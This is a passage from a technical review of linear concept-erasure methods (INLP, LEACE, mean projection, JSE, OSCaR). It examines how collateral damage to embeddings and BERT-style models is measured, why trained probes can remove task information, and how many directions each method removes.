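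Control concepts detect damage only to the attributes tested, as Avitan and colleagues acknowledge. Because they retrain the control probes on the edited vectors, these tests can also miss distortions that would disrupt a frozen layer.

A fair comparison has to consider erasure and damage together, since an eraser can always remove more of the concept by destroying more of everything else. Avitan and colleagues do this with a damage budget. Let Y_clean and Y_edit be a probe's accuracy on the control concept before and after the edit, averaged if there are several controls. Then

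ΔY = Y_edit − Y_clean, and control degradation D_Y = max(0, −ΔY).

An improvement counts as zero damage. An edit is within a budget of b percentage points if its damage, D_Y, is at most b. Avitan and colleagues use budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points. Leakage is D_S = S − S_floor, where S is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe for the erased concept and S_floor is the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. An iterative eraser produces a series of edits, from which they select the one within the budget that has the smallest |D_S|.

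Sometimes a method has no edit within the budget. Coverage records how often it has at least one:

coverage = (settings with at least one edit for which D_Y ≤ b) / (all settings),

where a setting is a combination such as one model and one concept. Average leakage includes only the covered settings, which can flatter a destructive method. The figures in this table are invented.

| Setting | Leakage before erasure | Method A | Method B |
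|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | over budget | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | over budget | 6 |
| Average over covered settings | | 0 | 2.5 |
| Coverage | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Method A seems perfect only because its average leaves out the two hard settings, where it has no results. On the easy settings, the methods tie. Leaving the vectors unedited satisfies any damage budget, so we could replace A's missing results with the unedited leakage, 20 and 24. A's average leakage would then be 11.

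Avitan and colleagues give a real example of this in Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser. One of their tables reports that it has zero leakage but covers only 13 of 39 text settings for budgets up to 5 points. Their main results table, however, shows Obliviator within budget in all 39 settings, with average leakage of at least 4 points and 13 settings at chance level. The zero may therefore be an average over only the settings where Obliviator succeeded, rather than all the settings it covers, which would make it look even better.

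The budget is somewhat loose. Avitan and colleagues appear to choose the best edit using the same test data on which they report the result, which favours methods that produce many candidate edits. The photograph test set has 300 images and five control attributes, so a one-point budget amounts to 15 answers out of 1,500.

### Neighbours, similarity and unsuspected damage

Some uses of embeddings don't involve a classifier. A search engine, for instance, ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's vector. To check whether erasure has disturbed the similarities between vectors, researchers can count how many of each word's nearest neighbours remain after the edit. They can also compare the model's similarity scores for pairs of words or sentences with human ratings, usually by rank correlation.

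These measures can reveal a rearrangement that no single labelled attribute would show. But a change in a word's neighbours is not always damage. Erasing gender, for example, should remove neighbours of "nurse" that were close only because they were feminine. Similarity scores also depend mostly on high-variance directions, so they can stay the same even when information in low-variance directions is lost.

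Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used search and similarity tasks to look for unanticipated damage. Embeddings of documents from several sources tend to group by source or language as well as by content, so a search may miss a relevant document because it comes from a different source or language. They used LEACE to remove information about source or language from the embeddings, and tested ten embedding models on congressional bills, executive orders, newspaper articles and court summaries.

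Erasure improved almost every result on the collections used to fit the erasers. With the largest E5 model, searching with a German or Italian summary of a Swiss ruling returned its counterpart in the other language as the top result 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% after. With the GIST-small model, clusters of bills and newspaper articles also matched human topic labels better, and the share of documents that belonged to their cluster's main topic rose from 38.0% to 54.9%.

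These gains don't rule out damage elsewhere. In the derivation by Fan and colleagues, the projection also changes the part of a vector that encodes content when content and source overlap, so damage is possible. They therefore applied two erasers, unchanged, to new benchmarks. One had been fitted to distinguish bills from newspaper articles, and the other to distinguish two sources of Supreme Court summaries. They used two embedding models and 16 tasks: five in legal search, three in news search and eight in sentence similarity.

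That makes 64 comparisons with the unedited vectors. The score fell in 19, rose in 18 and stayed the same to three decimal places in 27. The largest fall was 0.009 and the largest rise was 0.021, on scales where a perfect score is 1. The table gives the average over the five legal search tasks, scored by NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

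| Model | Unedited | Bills and news eraser | Court summary eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.506 |
| E5-base-v2 | 0.538 | 0.537 | 0.539 |

This is good evidence that removing one source distinction does little general harm. But each eraser separated only two sources, so it removed a single direction out of 384 for MiniLM or 768 for E5-base-v2 and could not have destroyed much other information.

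Fan and colleagues tested their language erasers on 28 translation-finding tasks with a stronger model, rather than on these 16 tasks. No score fell by more than 0.01, 15 scores changed by less than 0.01 in either direction, and the largest gain was 0.217. They acknowledge that Zhiqi Huang and colleagues got mixed results in 2024 when they used LEACE to remove language information for multilingual search.

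A test that finds no damage is convincing only if it would have detected damage. For comparison, Fan and colleagues removed the direction of greatest variance instead of the one LEACE chose, and average scores on the legal tasks fell from above 0.5 to between 0.03 and 0.04. Such a steep fall from removing one direction is surprising, especially because Kiepura and colleagues later found that removing only a few of the directions with the greatest variance generally had small effects on unfamiliar tasks. They tested removing between 1 and 32 directions.

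The results for broader erasers are a better check on the test's sensitivity. Erasers built from 32 learned directions lowered average legal search scores by 0.007 to 0.020, even though most had improved search or clustering on the collections used to fit them. The largest average fall for the single-direction LEACE erasers was about 0.001. Therefore, the benchmarks can detect moderate damage, at least of the kind that affects search.

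### Language modelling loss and general benchmarks

The broadest test of a language model is how well it still predicts text. Language modelling loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Belrose and colleagues report it in bits per byte so that they can compare models that divide text into different units. An increase of one bit per byte means the model gives the correct text half as much probability per byte as before.

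The model's prediction loss reflects damage to anything the model uses for prediction, including abilities that nobody has labeled. But it is an average, so damage to rare abilities can barely change it. If an edit raises the loss by 5 bits on one byte in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.005 bits per byte. The loss also includes any intended effect of the edit, because a model that used the erased concept should predict worse without it.

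Researchers can supplement the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's full set of probabilities before and after the edit. It detects changes even when the most likely word stays the same. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports both accuracy and divergence for BERT, and the two measures can rank edits differently. In two separate trials that each removed 41 random directions, accuracy fell by 0.14 points with a divergence of 0.28 in one, and by 0.41 points with a divergence of 0.02 in the other.

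General benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning more directly. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, so guessing gives 25%. It can reveal a broad loss of knowledge that raises language modelling loss only slightly. A narrow loss is harder to see because, if the subjects count equally, a 20-point fall in one lowers the overall score by only 0.35 points. The score also stays the same when a model picks the same answers with less confidence, and it is weak evidence of whether the model can write fluently. Researchers who erase whole bodies of knowledge therefore separately score efficacy (whether the target knowledge is gone) and specificity (whether related knowledge has survived).

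### Random directions as a control

None of these measures separates the effect of losing the concept from the effect of disturbing the network in any way, so researchers use a random-subspace control. They remove the same number of randomly chosen directions as the eraser did and compare the damage. If erasing the concept does much more harm, the excess presumably comes from what the erased directions contained.

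Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran this control on BERT's final vectors, which gave a word prediction accuracy of 94.12% before any edit. They erased syntactic dependency labels, fine-grained part-of-speech tags and coarse part-of-speech tags.

| Eraser | Dependency: erased / random | Fine tags: erased / random | Coarse tags: erased / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
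| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the concept always lowered accuracy more than the random removal, which barely affected it. With INLP, the random removal lowered accuracy more in two of the three cases. In those two cases, the drop after INLP is not evidence that BERT relied on the erased labels.

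The INLP comparison removes as many random directions as INLP does, but that doesn't make the two edits equally large. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count 779 INLP directions for dependency labels and 765 for fine tags, while BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. That many random directions span all or nearly all of the space, so removing them leaves almost nothing. INLP's directions must overlap, or removing them would have left almost nothing too.

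When the eraser removes few directions, removing random directions instead tends to be too weak a control. A random direction in 768 dimensions carries on average 1/768 of the variance, so removing 17 of them removes about 2%. The directions that encode a concept may carry far more. In the Swiss court summaries, for example, Fan and colleagues found that the direction of greatest variance separated German from French almost exactly. Removing it would change the vectors much more than removing a random direction, even if the network did not use language as such. So if removing random directions does no harm, that may show only that the network makes little use of the random directions.

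Kiepura and colleagues made the random control stronger by matching how far the vectors moved. They also passed their random directions to LEACE, which removed whatever covaried with them and so favoured directions with high variance. They still needed 40 to 43 random directions on the Swiss rulings to move the vectors as far as an eraser with 32 learned ones did. The matched control raised the share of rulings found in the top ten from 49.2% to 91.1%, almost the same as the 91.4% with the learned directions. But a linear probe identified the language better after the random removal, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.62 after the learned removal, where 0.5 is chance. Nearly all of the improvement in search therefore came from a broad change to the vectors, while the removal of language depended more on the choice of directions.

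A control matched for distance may still miss the directions the network uses most, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also repeated the restoration test from amnesic probing, in which the model gets the correct labels back after erasure. For dependency labels, accuracy reached 87.06% after INLP, 96.75% after mean projection and 96.58% after LEACE. The lower figure for INLP suggests that it destroyed more unrelated information. But accuracy with the other two methods exceeded the unedited model's 94.12%, so the added labels and retraining must do more than replace what erasure removed. Full recovery therefore does not prove that nothing else was lost.

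## When the probe mistakes task features for the concept

INLP and R-LACE use a trained classifier to find the directions they remove. If the classifier's direction for gender also partly encodes profession, erasing gender deletes some information about profession too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the gender signal alone allows perfect accuracy, so the classifier does not need profession as an extra clue.

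### Why a perfect probe still leans towards the task

Their proof assumes conditions that should favour a clean probe, one that uses only gender. The representation's coordinates are divided into concept features, which change when the concept changes in the input, and task features, which are all the others. A linear probe can predict the concept without error from the concept features alone, so the task features cannot improve its accuracy.

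The probe in the proof is a max-margin classifier, which is a linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. That distance is called the margin. Logistic regression, a common choice of probe, approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

The margin points are the training points nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only concept features. By Lemma 3.1, if some weighted sum of the task features also separates these few points by concept, the max-margin probe gives the task features a nonzero weight.

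Four invented points show why. The first coordinate is gender (positive for men) and the second is profession (positive for surgeons). The table gives each point's distance from the boundary as the probe's direction tilts from the gender axis towards the profession axis.

| | Position | Gender only | 20° tilt | 45° tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| Male nurse | (3, −1) | 3 | 2.48 | 1.41 |
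| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| Female surgeon | (−3, 1) | 3 | 2.48 | 1.41 |

All three probes identify everyone's gender correctly. But the margin, the smallest number in each column, grows from 1 to 1.41. No direction gives a margin larger than 1.41, so the max-margin probe weights profession as heavily as gender.

The general proof uses the same trade-off. Tilting by a small angle θ multiplies a margin point's original distance by cos θ, which reduces it by a fraction of about θ²/2. The tilt also adds a contribution from the task features proportional to sin θ, which is about θ. For a small enough angle, the gain exceeds the loss. Points further from the boundary may lose some distance, but they start far enough away that this doesn't reduce the margin.

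The probe tilts by 45° regardless of the sizes of the four groups, even if they are equally large and gender is uncorrelated with profession. The lemma's condition is also easy to meet when a representation has more task features than margin points, because some weighted sum of those features will almost always separate the points, even by chance.

However, the lemma proves only that the weight is not zero. A tiny weight would do little harm, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the problem.

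### How a fair classifier comes to depend on gender

Theorem 3.2 follows what happens when INLP projects along a tilted direction. If the tilt is θ, the new profession coordinate is

cos²θ × profession − sin θ cos θ × gender.

At 45°, the projection changes the profession coordinate to (profession − gender)/2. Suppose a frozen profession classifier ignores gender and labels anyone with a positive profession coordinate a surgeon and anyone with a negative one a nurse. It correctly labels a male surgeon and a female surgeon whose (gender, profession) coordinates are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The projection changes their profession coordinates to −1 and 2, so the classifier now labels the man a nurse and the woman a surgeon. The labels differ only because of gender, since both people had the same profession coordinate before the projection.

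The edit also fails to remove gender. In the table, the male surgeon and the female nurse both move to (0, 0), which erases the difference between their professions. The male nurse moves to (2, −2) and the female surgeon to (−2, 2), so a probe can still tell their genders apart. A second INLP round removes the remaining direction and sends all four points to zero. No later step can recover the information lost in the first round, because a projection is not invertible.

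The theorem also covers an extreme case in which the probe uses only task features. INLP would then damage the task information and leave the concept intact. Kumar, Tan and Sharma consider this case very unlikely, and their lemma rules it out for an exact max-margin probe. The concept features separate all the points by assumption, so adding them to a probe that uses only task features would widen its margin. An imperfectly trained probe could still rely almost entirely on task features.

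Finally, according to the theorem, each round shortens the vectors if they still have a component along the direction it removes, so enough rounds can reduce the whole representation to zero. In the experiments on real text, the vectors became shorter but did not shrink to zero. Kumar, Tan and Sharma suggest that features unrelated to the concept survived.

### Tests on classifiers that never used the concept

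To measure the damage, they needed classifiers that did not rely on the concept, so they trained each one on examples with a single value of it. For instance, a classifier that has seen only sentences without negation words cannot learn to use negation. Removing the concept should then leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
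|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words, such as "never", in the second sentence |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race, inferred from dialect and location |
| Synthetic text | Does the text contain number words? | Length of the text |

For the real text, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and for the synthetic text, they added up ready-made word vectors. They then ran about 20 rounds of INLP with the task classifier frozen. They varied the correlation between task and concept labels in the data used to fit INLP, measuring it as the share of examples where the two labels agree, with 50% meaning no correlation.

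On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every level of agreement above 50%. On the two Twitter tasks, it fell below 60%. On the synthetic text, it eventually reached chance at every level, including 50%, and it fell faster when agreement was higher. Correlation cannot explain the drop at 50%, so the number of rounds is a likely cause.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic text, the researchers measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed when they changed an input's length. At 80% agreement, the classifier's accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing the length shifted the prediction by about 25 percentage points, even though the original classifier had ignored length. Retraining the task classifier after each round reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when agreement was above 80%.

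These results undermine the use of INLP in amnesic probing, because accuracy fell although the classifier had never used the erased attribute.

But the experiments on real text differ from the lemma's favourable case. Training on a single value of the concept seems to have kept the concept out of the representation, since a new probe for negation, gender or race did no better than chance when its training data had no correlation between the concept and the task. When the two were correlated, the probes could succeed only by using task features. Linear guardedness requires removing those features too, because they predict the concept across the whole population. Kumar, Tan and Sharma count this removal as a failure because they want to remove only the features that the concept itself causes. On the synthetic text, the vectors did contain the concept, so the collapse there is better evidence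 that INLP damages task features when the concept is present.

### A score for reliance on the concept

It is usually impossible to change only the concept in real text, so Kumar, Tan and Sharma propose a spuriousness score. It uses the minority group, which consists of the examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. If f is the classifier under test and f* is a clean classifier, the score is

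ψ(f) = |1 − (minority accuracy of f) / (minority accuracy of f*)|.

If the clean classifier gets 80% of the minority right and f gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, the correlation between the score and the effect of actually changing the length was 0.83 with 10% label noise and 0.95 with 30%.

The score covers only the minority, so it doesn't show when an eraser has overcorrected. An eraser can overcorrect so that the classifier does well on the minority and poorly on everyone else, as happens in experiments with erasers based on averages.

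### Averages avoid one error but not the other

Mean projection and LEACE do not use a trained probe, so the geometry of the margin points does not affect them. If the four groups in the table are the same size, the average man is at (2, 0) and the average woman is at (−2, 0). The line between these averages is the gender axis, so removing it leaves profession untouched. The max-margin probe would tilt 45° from that axis.

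When gender and profession are correlated, the line between the average man and the average woman also tilts. If 90% of men are surgeons and 90% of women are nurses, the average man is at 0.9 × (1, 1) + 0.1 × (3, −1) = (1.2, 0.8) and the average woman is at (−1.2, −0.8), so the line leans 34° towards profession. This tilt follows from linear guardedness itself, for the same reason as in the earlier two-coordinate example, whereas the max-margin probe's tilt comes from how it is trained.

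The resulting damage can be large. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) used Waterbirds, a set of bird images. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the concept is whether the background is water or land. They trained on images in which bird and background usually matched, then tested on images in which the two were unrelated. When 90% of the training images matched, worst-group accuracy was 72.4% without erasure and 61.1% with LEACE, even though they refitted the classifier after erasure.

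LEACE had overcorrected. The classifier got 91% and 95% right in the two groups where bird and background did not match, but only 61% and 79% in the two where they did. If we use the classifier trained on images with no correlation as a stand-in for a clean one, the spuriousness score, computed from the average of the two minority groups, is about 0.03 for LEACE and 0.17 for the unedited model. LEACE therefore scores much better, even though its worst-group accuracy is 11 points lower than the unedited model's.

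### Balancing the data before fitting

One remedy is to fit the eraser on data in which every combination of task label and concept value has the same weight. If the task label is profession and the concept is gender, the difference between the average representations of men and women then equals the average of the differences within each profession, so any difference between professions that is the same for men and women cancels out.

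The Waterbirds results are consistent with this. When bird and background were uncorrelated in training, LEACE, INLP, R-LACE and the unedited model all had a worst-group accuracy of 87% to 88%. However, the network had also trained on the uncorrelated images and may have learned to rely less on the background, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of balancing the eraser's data. The MultiNLI experiment isolates it better because the classifier stayed the same throughout. In that experiment, INLP on uncorrelated data did not reduce accuracy to chance, although the concept was also missing from the representation.

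A probe trained on equal numbers of men and women can still rely on profession, because most of the men could be surgeons. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained linear probes on equal numbers of examples with and without a concept. The probes were often highly accurate but relied heavily on features that accompany the concept without being necessary for it. A max-margin probe can tilt toward profession even when all four combinations of gender and profession are equally common, as the invented points show. Balancing the four groups does prevent at least this kind of tilt in an eraser based on averages.

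Balancing requires task labels and can waste data. If the concept and task labels match in 900 of 1,000 examples, with 450 in each matching combination and 50 in each mismatched one, cutting every group to 50 leaves 200 examples. Giving more weight to the rare combinations keeps all the data, but the averages then depend heavily on a few examples.

As in the earlier two-coordinate example, the balanced eraser also gives up linear guardedness in a population where gender and profession are correlated.

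### Estimating the two subspaces together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), the method that Holstege and colleagues propose, looks for task directions and concept directions at the same time. It assumes that the two sets are orthogonal, and works as follows:

1. Train two logistic regressions together, one for the task and one for the concept, and force their directions to be perpendicular.
2. Test the task direction. It must predict the task better than a majority guess does, and predict the task better than it predicts the concept. If it passes, project it out of a working copy of the data and return to step 1.
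3. When no further task direction passes, apply the corresponding tests to the latest concept direction. If it passes, add it to the list of directions to erase.
4. Remove the listed concept directions from the original data, restore the task directions and start again. Stop when a concept direction fails its tests.

The eraser then projects out only the listed concept directions. INLP already tests whether a direction predicts the concept. JSE adds a test of whether the direction predicts the task better than it predicts the concept, and does not remove the direction if so. Both tests compare cross-entropy losses, averaged over the four combinations of labels.

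The table compares worst-group accuracy when 50% and 90% of the training labels agree. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the concept is sex. In this version of MultiNLI, the concept is a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence.

| | Waterbirds: 50% / 90% | CelebA: 50% / 90% | MultiNLI: 50% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 87.3 / 72.4 | 81.3 / 55.3 | 81.5 / 49.7 |
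| INLP | 87.4 / 71.8 | 81.3 / 57.4 | 81.5 / 48.1 |
| R-LACE | 87.5 / 57.4 | 82.0 / 57.2 | 81.5 / 61.2 |
| LEACE | 87.6 / 61.1 | 82.5 / 59.6 | 81.4 / 67.6 |
| JSE | 87.6 / 87.8 | 80.9 / 74.4 | 81.4 / 63.4 |

JSE loses nothing on Waterbirds and does much better than the other methods on CelebA, but LEACE beats it by about four points on MultiNLI at 90% agreement. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT made its task and concept features overlap, which would violate the orthogonality assumption.

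They also repeated the check on a classifier that had never used the concept, a BERT model fine-tuned only on sentences without the exclamation marks. JSE was the only eraser that did not reduce its performance. The other erasers reduced it more as the correlation in the data used to fit them increased.

A direct test of the orthogonality assumption used artificial data in which the true task and concept directions were 75° apart instead of 90°. JSE removed a little of the task information and left a little of the concept information, but still did better than the other methods. It also had trouble separating the two when the correlation was high and the sample was small.

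Like balancing, JSE needs task labels and does not guarantee linear guardedness. It also protects only the task it was given, not other useful attributes that correlate with the concept.

### Rotating gender away from occupation

Both remedies still delete the gender directions. *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that this can be a mistake, because some gender associations are correct. Dev, Li and colleagues tested a model that uses GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model gave a 97% probability that "A woman sold a watch" follows from "A matriarch sold a watch". After they projected out the gender direction, the probability fell to 16%.

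OSCaR instead makes the gender and occupation directions perpendicular by keeping one fixed and rotating the other. In the experiments, the occupation direction stayed fixed and the direction from "he" to "she" turned. OSCaR changes only the part of each vector that lies in the plane containing both directions, and vectors between the two directions turn by a proportional amount. If the directions start 60° apart, the gender direction turns by 30°, and a vector halfway between them turns by 15°, from 30° to 45° away from the occupation direction.

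Dev and colleagues measured the effect with two kinds of sentence pairs. In the stereotype test, the model should not infer gender from an occupation such as "doctor". In the retention tests, it should classify "lady" as implying "woman" and contradicting "man". The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GloVe vectors.

| | Stereotype test | Correct implications | Correct contradictions |
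|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.6 | 96.7 | 88.8 |
| One projection | 39.7 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| INLP, 35 rounds | 53.9 | 79.3 | 63.4 |
| OSCaR | 41.4 | 91.1 | 75.9 |

OSCaR does a little better than a single projection on all three tests. INLP removes more of the stereotypes but also more of the valid information. With RoBERTa, OSCaR scored 58.8% on the stereotype test, compared with 41.8% for a single projection, and both scored at least 99% on the retention tests. However, Dev and colleagues let RoBERTa's weights change during later training, so the model could have relearned what the edit had disturbed.

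OSCaR's rotation preserves each vector's length and the order of directions within the plane, so anyone who knows the rotation can reverse it, and no information is erased. *VERB* (2021) notes that the two concepts become orthogonal as a whole, but associations between individual words can remain. A linear probe may also still find gender, which is expected because OSCaR is designed to keep the link between "matriarch" and "woman".

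## How many dimensions are removed and what each one costs

OSCaR's rotation keeps every dimension of the vectors, whereas a projection removes some. The number removed depends at least as much on the erasure method as on the concept. For example, one method removes a single direction to hide gender from a linear classifier, while another removes a hundred.

### Why one direction can be enough

For linear guardedness, an eraser never has to remove more than k − 1 directions for a concept with k classes. Let zⱼ be 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else, pⱼ the share of the data in that class, μⱼ the average vector of the class and μ the overall average. As *LEACE* shows, column j of the cross-covariance matrix is then

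Cov(x, zⱼ) = pⱼ(μⱼ − μ).

The eraser has to send every column of the cross-covariance matrix between the representation and the labels to zero. Each example belongs to exactly one class, so the labels zⱼ always add up to 1. Since a constant has zero covariance with everything, the columns add up to zero, and the last one follows from the others. With k classes, the eraser therefore needs to remove at most k − 1 directions. Two class averages define a line, so one direction is removed. Three usually define a plane, which requires removing two, but if all three lie on one line, removing one is enough.

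INLP is not designed to find this minimum, and with more than two classes it can remove up to one direction per class in every round. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for linear regression, INLP generally removes the wrong directions. The direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the label. INLP instead removes the direction of the regression's weights, which generally differs because the weights also depend on how noisy each coordinate is.

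Suppose that gender z is +1 or −1 in equal shares, and that two coordinates record it with independent noise, of variance 1 in x₁ and 3 in x₂:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = z + more noise.

Both coordinates covary equally with z, so the direction to remove is (1, 1). Removing it leaves x₁ − x₂, in which z cancels out. But a regression that predicts z gives the less noisy coordinate, x₁, three times as much weight as x₂, so INLP removes the direction (3, 1). That leaves x₁ − 3x₂, which equals −2z plus noise and still explains 12.5% of the variance in z. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes the only dimension left.

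INLP often uses support vector machines, whose direction depends mainly on the outermost points of each class, as with the tilted probes of the previous section. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that removing that direction guarantees only that no linear classifier can still be perfect, a condition met even if the best one misclassifies a single example.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from the large number of rounds that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions in the vectors. Two years later, the R-LACE paper found that removing one direction was enough for GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier initially separated masculine from feminine words perfectly, but its accuracy fell to almost 50% after R-LACE removed that direction, and removing more made no further difference. With INLP, accuracy fell gradually and was still above chance after 20 directions. Both findings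 can be true. In the example above, each coordinate predicts gender on its own, so a researcher could count two gender directions, but removing the right one is enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender.

The choice of directions matters as much for erasure as for damage. In the 2020 experiments, removing ten directions with INLP lowered gender-prediction accuracy on GloVe embeddings from 100% to 54.4%. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

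### One projection or thirty-five

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments with mean projection, using 7,500 masculine, 7,500 feminine and 7,500 neutral words. With two classes, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP took 14 rounds to match it. With neutral words as a third class, two projections did slightly better than 12 rounds of INLP.

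They then compared mean projection with the full 35 rounds of INLP from the original experiments. They counted changes among the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and 22 first names, and measured agreement with the human similarity ratings of word pairs in SimLex-999. WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test, measures how much closer male names are than female names to stereotypically male topics. A score of zero means no difference.

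| | Mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours changed, random words | 8 of 120 | 43 of 120 |
| Neighbours changed, first names | 24 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| SimLex-999 correlation (0.373 unedited) | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WEAT, career and family | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| WEAT, mathematics and art | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| WEAT, science and art | 0.110 | −0.310 |

After mean projection, first names had 24 new neighbours. Fourteen of these were other first names, including five of the opposite gender, as one would hope after erasing gender. After INLP, first names had 56 new neighbours, 46 of which were not regularly spelled names.

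INLP seems to do better in the other rows. Its vectors match human judgement more closely, and two of the three stereotypes nearly disappear. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that gender had been distorting the similarity scores. If so, the later rounds might have removed subtle traces of gender that a single projection misses.

The timing is evidence against this, because the SimLex score rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could barely detect gender any more. A nonlinear classifier also recovered gender slightly more often after INLP (85.0%) than after mean projection (81.6%), which is hard to explain if INLP had erased more gender information.

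Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced INLP's rounds with random projections, repeating each combination 500 times. One mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave an average SimLex score of 0.478, and eight INLP rounds followed by 27 random projections gave 0.486. INLP's own score of 0.489 lies within the 95% range of both. Using only random projections, 35 in total, gave 0.447, a gain nearly two-thirds as large as INLP's. They attribute the improvement to the loss of dimensions in general. This is mostly right, though the gap between 0.447 and 0.478 suggests that removing gender first also helps. Their random sampling favoured high-variance directions, so the projections changed the embeddings more than purely random ones would.

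Mean projection followed by random projections also reproduced most of INLP's WEAT results. The career score was about the same as with INLP, the mathematics score was slightly worse, and the science score was close to zero instead of negative. Random projections alone slightly raised the scores in most cases, so the targeted mean projection was necessary. INLP's scores fell to the level of mean projection within two to four rounds, rose again, and then dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25.

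Improvements after erasure need a random-subspace control as much as losses do. Without one, the SimLex result looks like evidence that gender information makes word similarity scores less accurate. A score can also rise even when erasure damages other information. INLP raised the correlation with human ratings but replaced more than a third of the neighbours of random words.

### What each direction costs in BERT

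Amnesic probing measures how much a model's performance changes when a concept is removed, so mistaking general damage for an effect of the concept is a bigger problem there. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six properties from BERT's final vectors and compared the damage to word prediction with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any edit was 94% because it could see the word it had to predict.

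| Erased property | Classes | Directions removed | Accuracy, random removal | Accuracy, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 93.86 | 94.32 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Named entities | 19 | 133 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Dependency labels | 41 | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 |

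In the random column, the accuracy lost per direction removed rises steeply. It is about 0.02 points for each of the first 264 directions, about 0.1 between 264 and 585, and about 0.3 between 585 and 738. BERT's vectors seem to spread the identity of a word over many dimensions, so the remaining dimensions can compensate for the missing ones until few are left.

The worst possible result is an accuracy of about 4.7%. In a second set of experiments, Elazar and colleagues hid the word, so that BERT had to guess it from context. INLP then removed 820 directions for dependency labels, more than the representation's 768 dimensions. Accuracy was 4.67% after both INLP and random removal, presumably because BERT gave the same answer every time. Removing 738 random directions already brings accuracy so close to this minimum that the test can hardly distinguish a harmful erasure from a harmless one.

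INLP's directions overlap, so it removes fewer dimensions than directions. In the repetition by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, removing 779 directions for dependency labels lowered the rank of the test vectors, the number of independent dimensions they occupy, from 739 to 110. The average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.31 after INLP and 0.92 after LEACE.

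Some of the drop in accuracy after INLP comes from removing the concept itself. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from BERT's representations of masked words, its accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT also made the kind of mistakes expected from losing part-of-speech information. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the erasure.

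Dobrzeniecka and colleagues similarly broke down accuracy for all three erasers. Accuracy on determiners fell by 79 points with INLP and by 68 with both mean projection and LEACE. Accuracy on particles, such as the "to" in "to run", fell by 44 points with INLP and not at all with the other two. The drop on particles looks like collateral loss, but the samples are tiny, and a fall of 44.44 points could be as few as four particles out of nine.

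The number of directions removed can also change the conclusion about where a network uses a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. INLP lowered the rank by 360 over 20 rounds, yet a classifier still identified the tags more often than always guessing the most common tag would. LEACE lowered the rank by 17. Erasure with LEACE barely hurt word prediction before layer 8 and hurt it most at layer 11, the second to last, whereas INLP hurt it most at layer 6.

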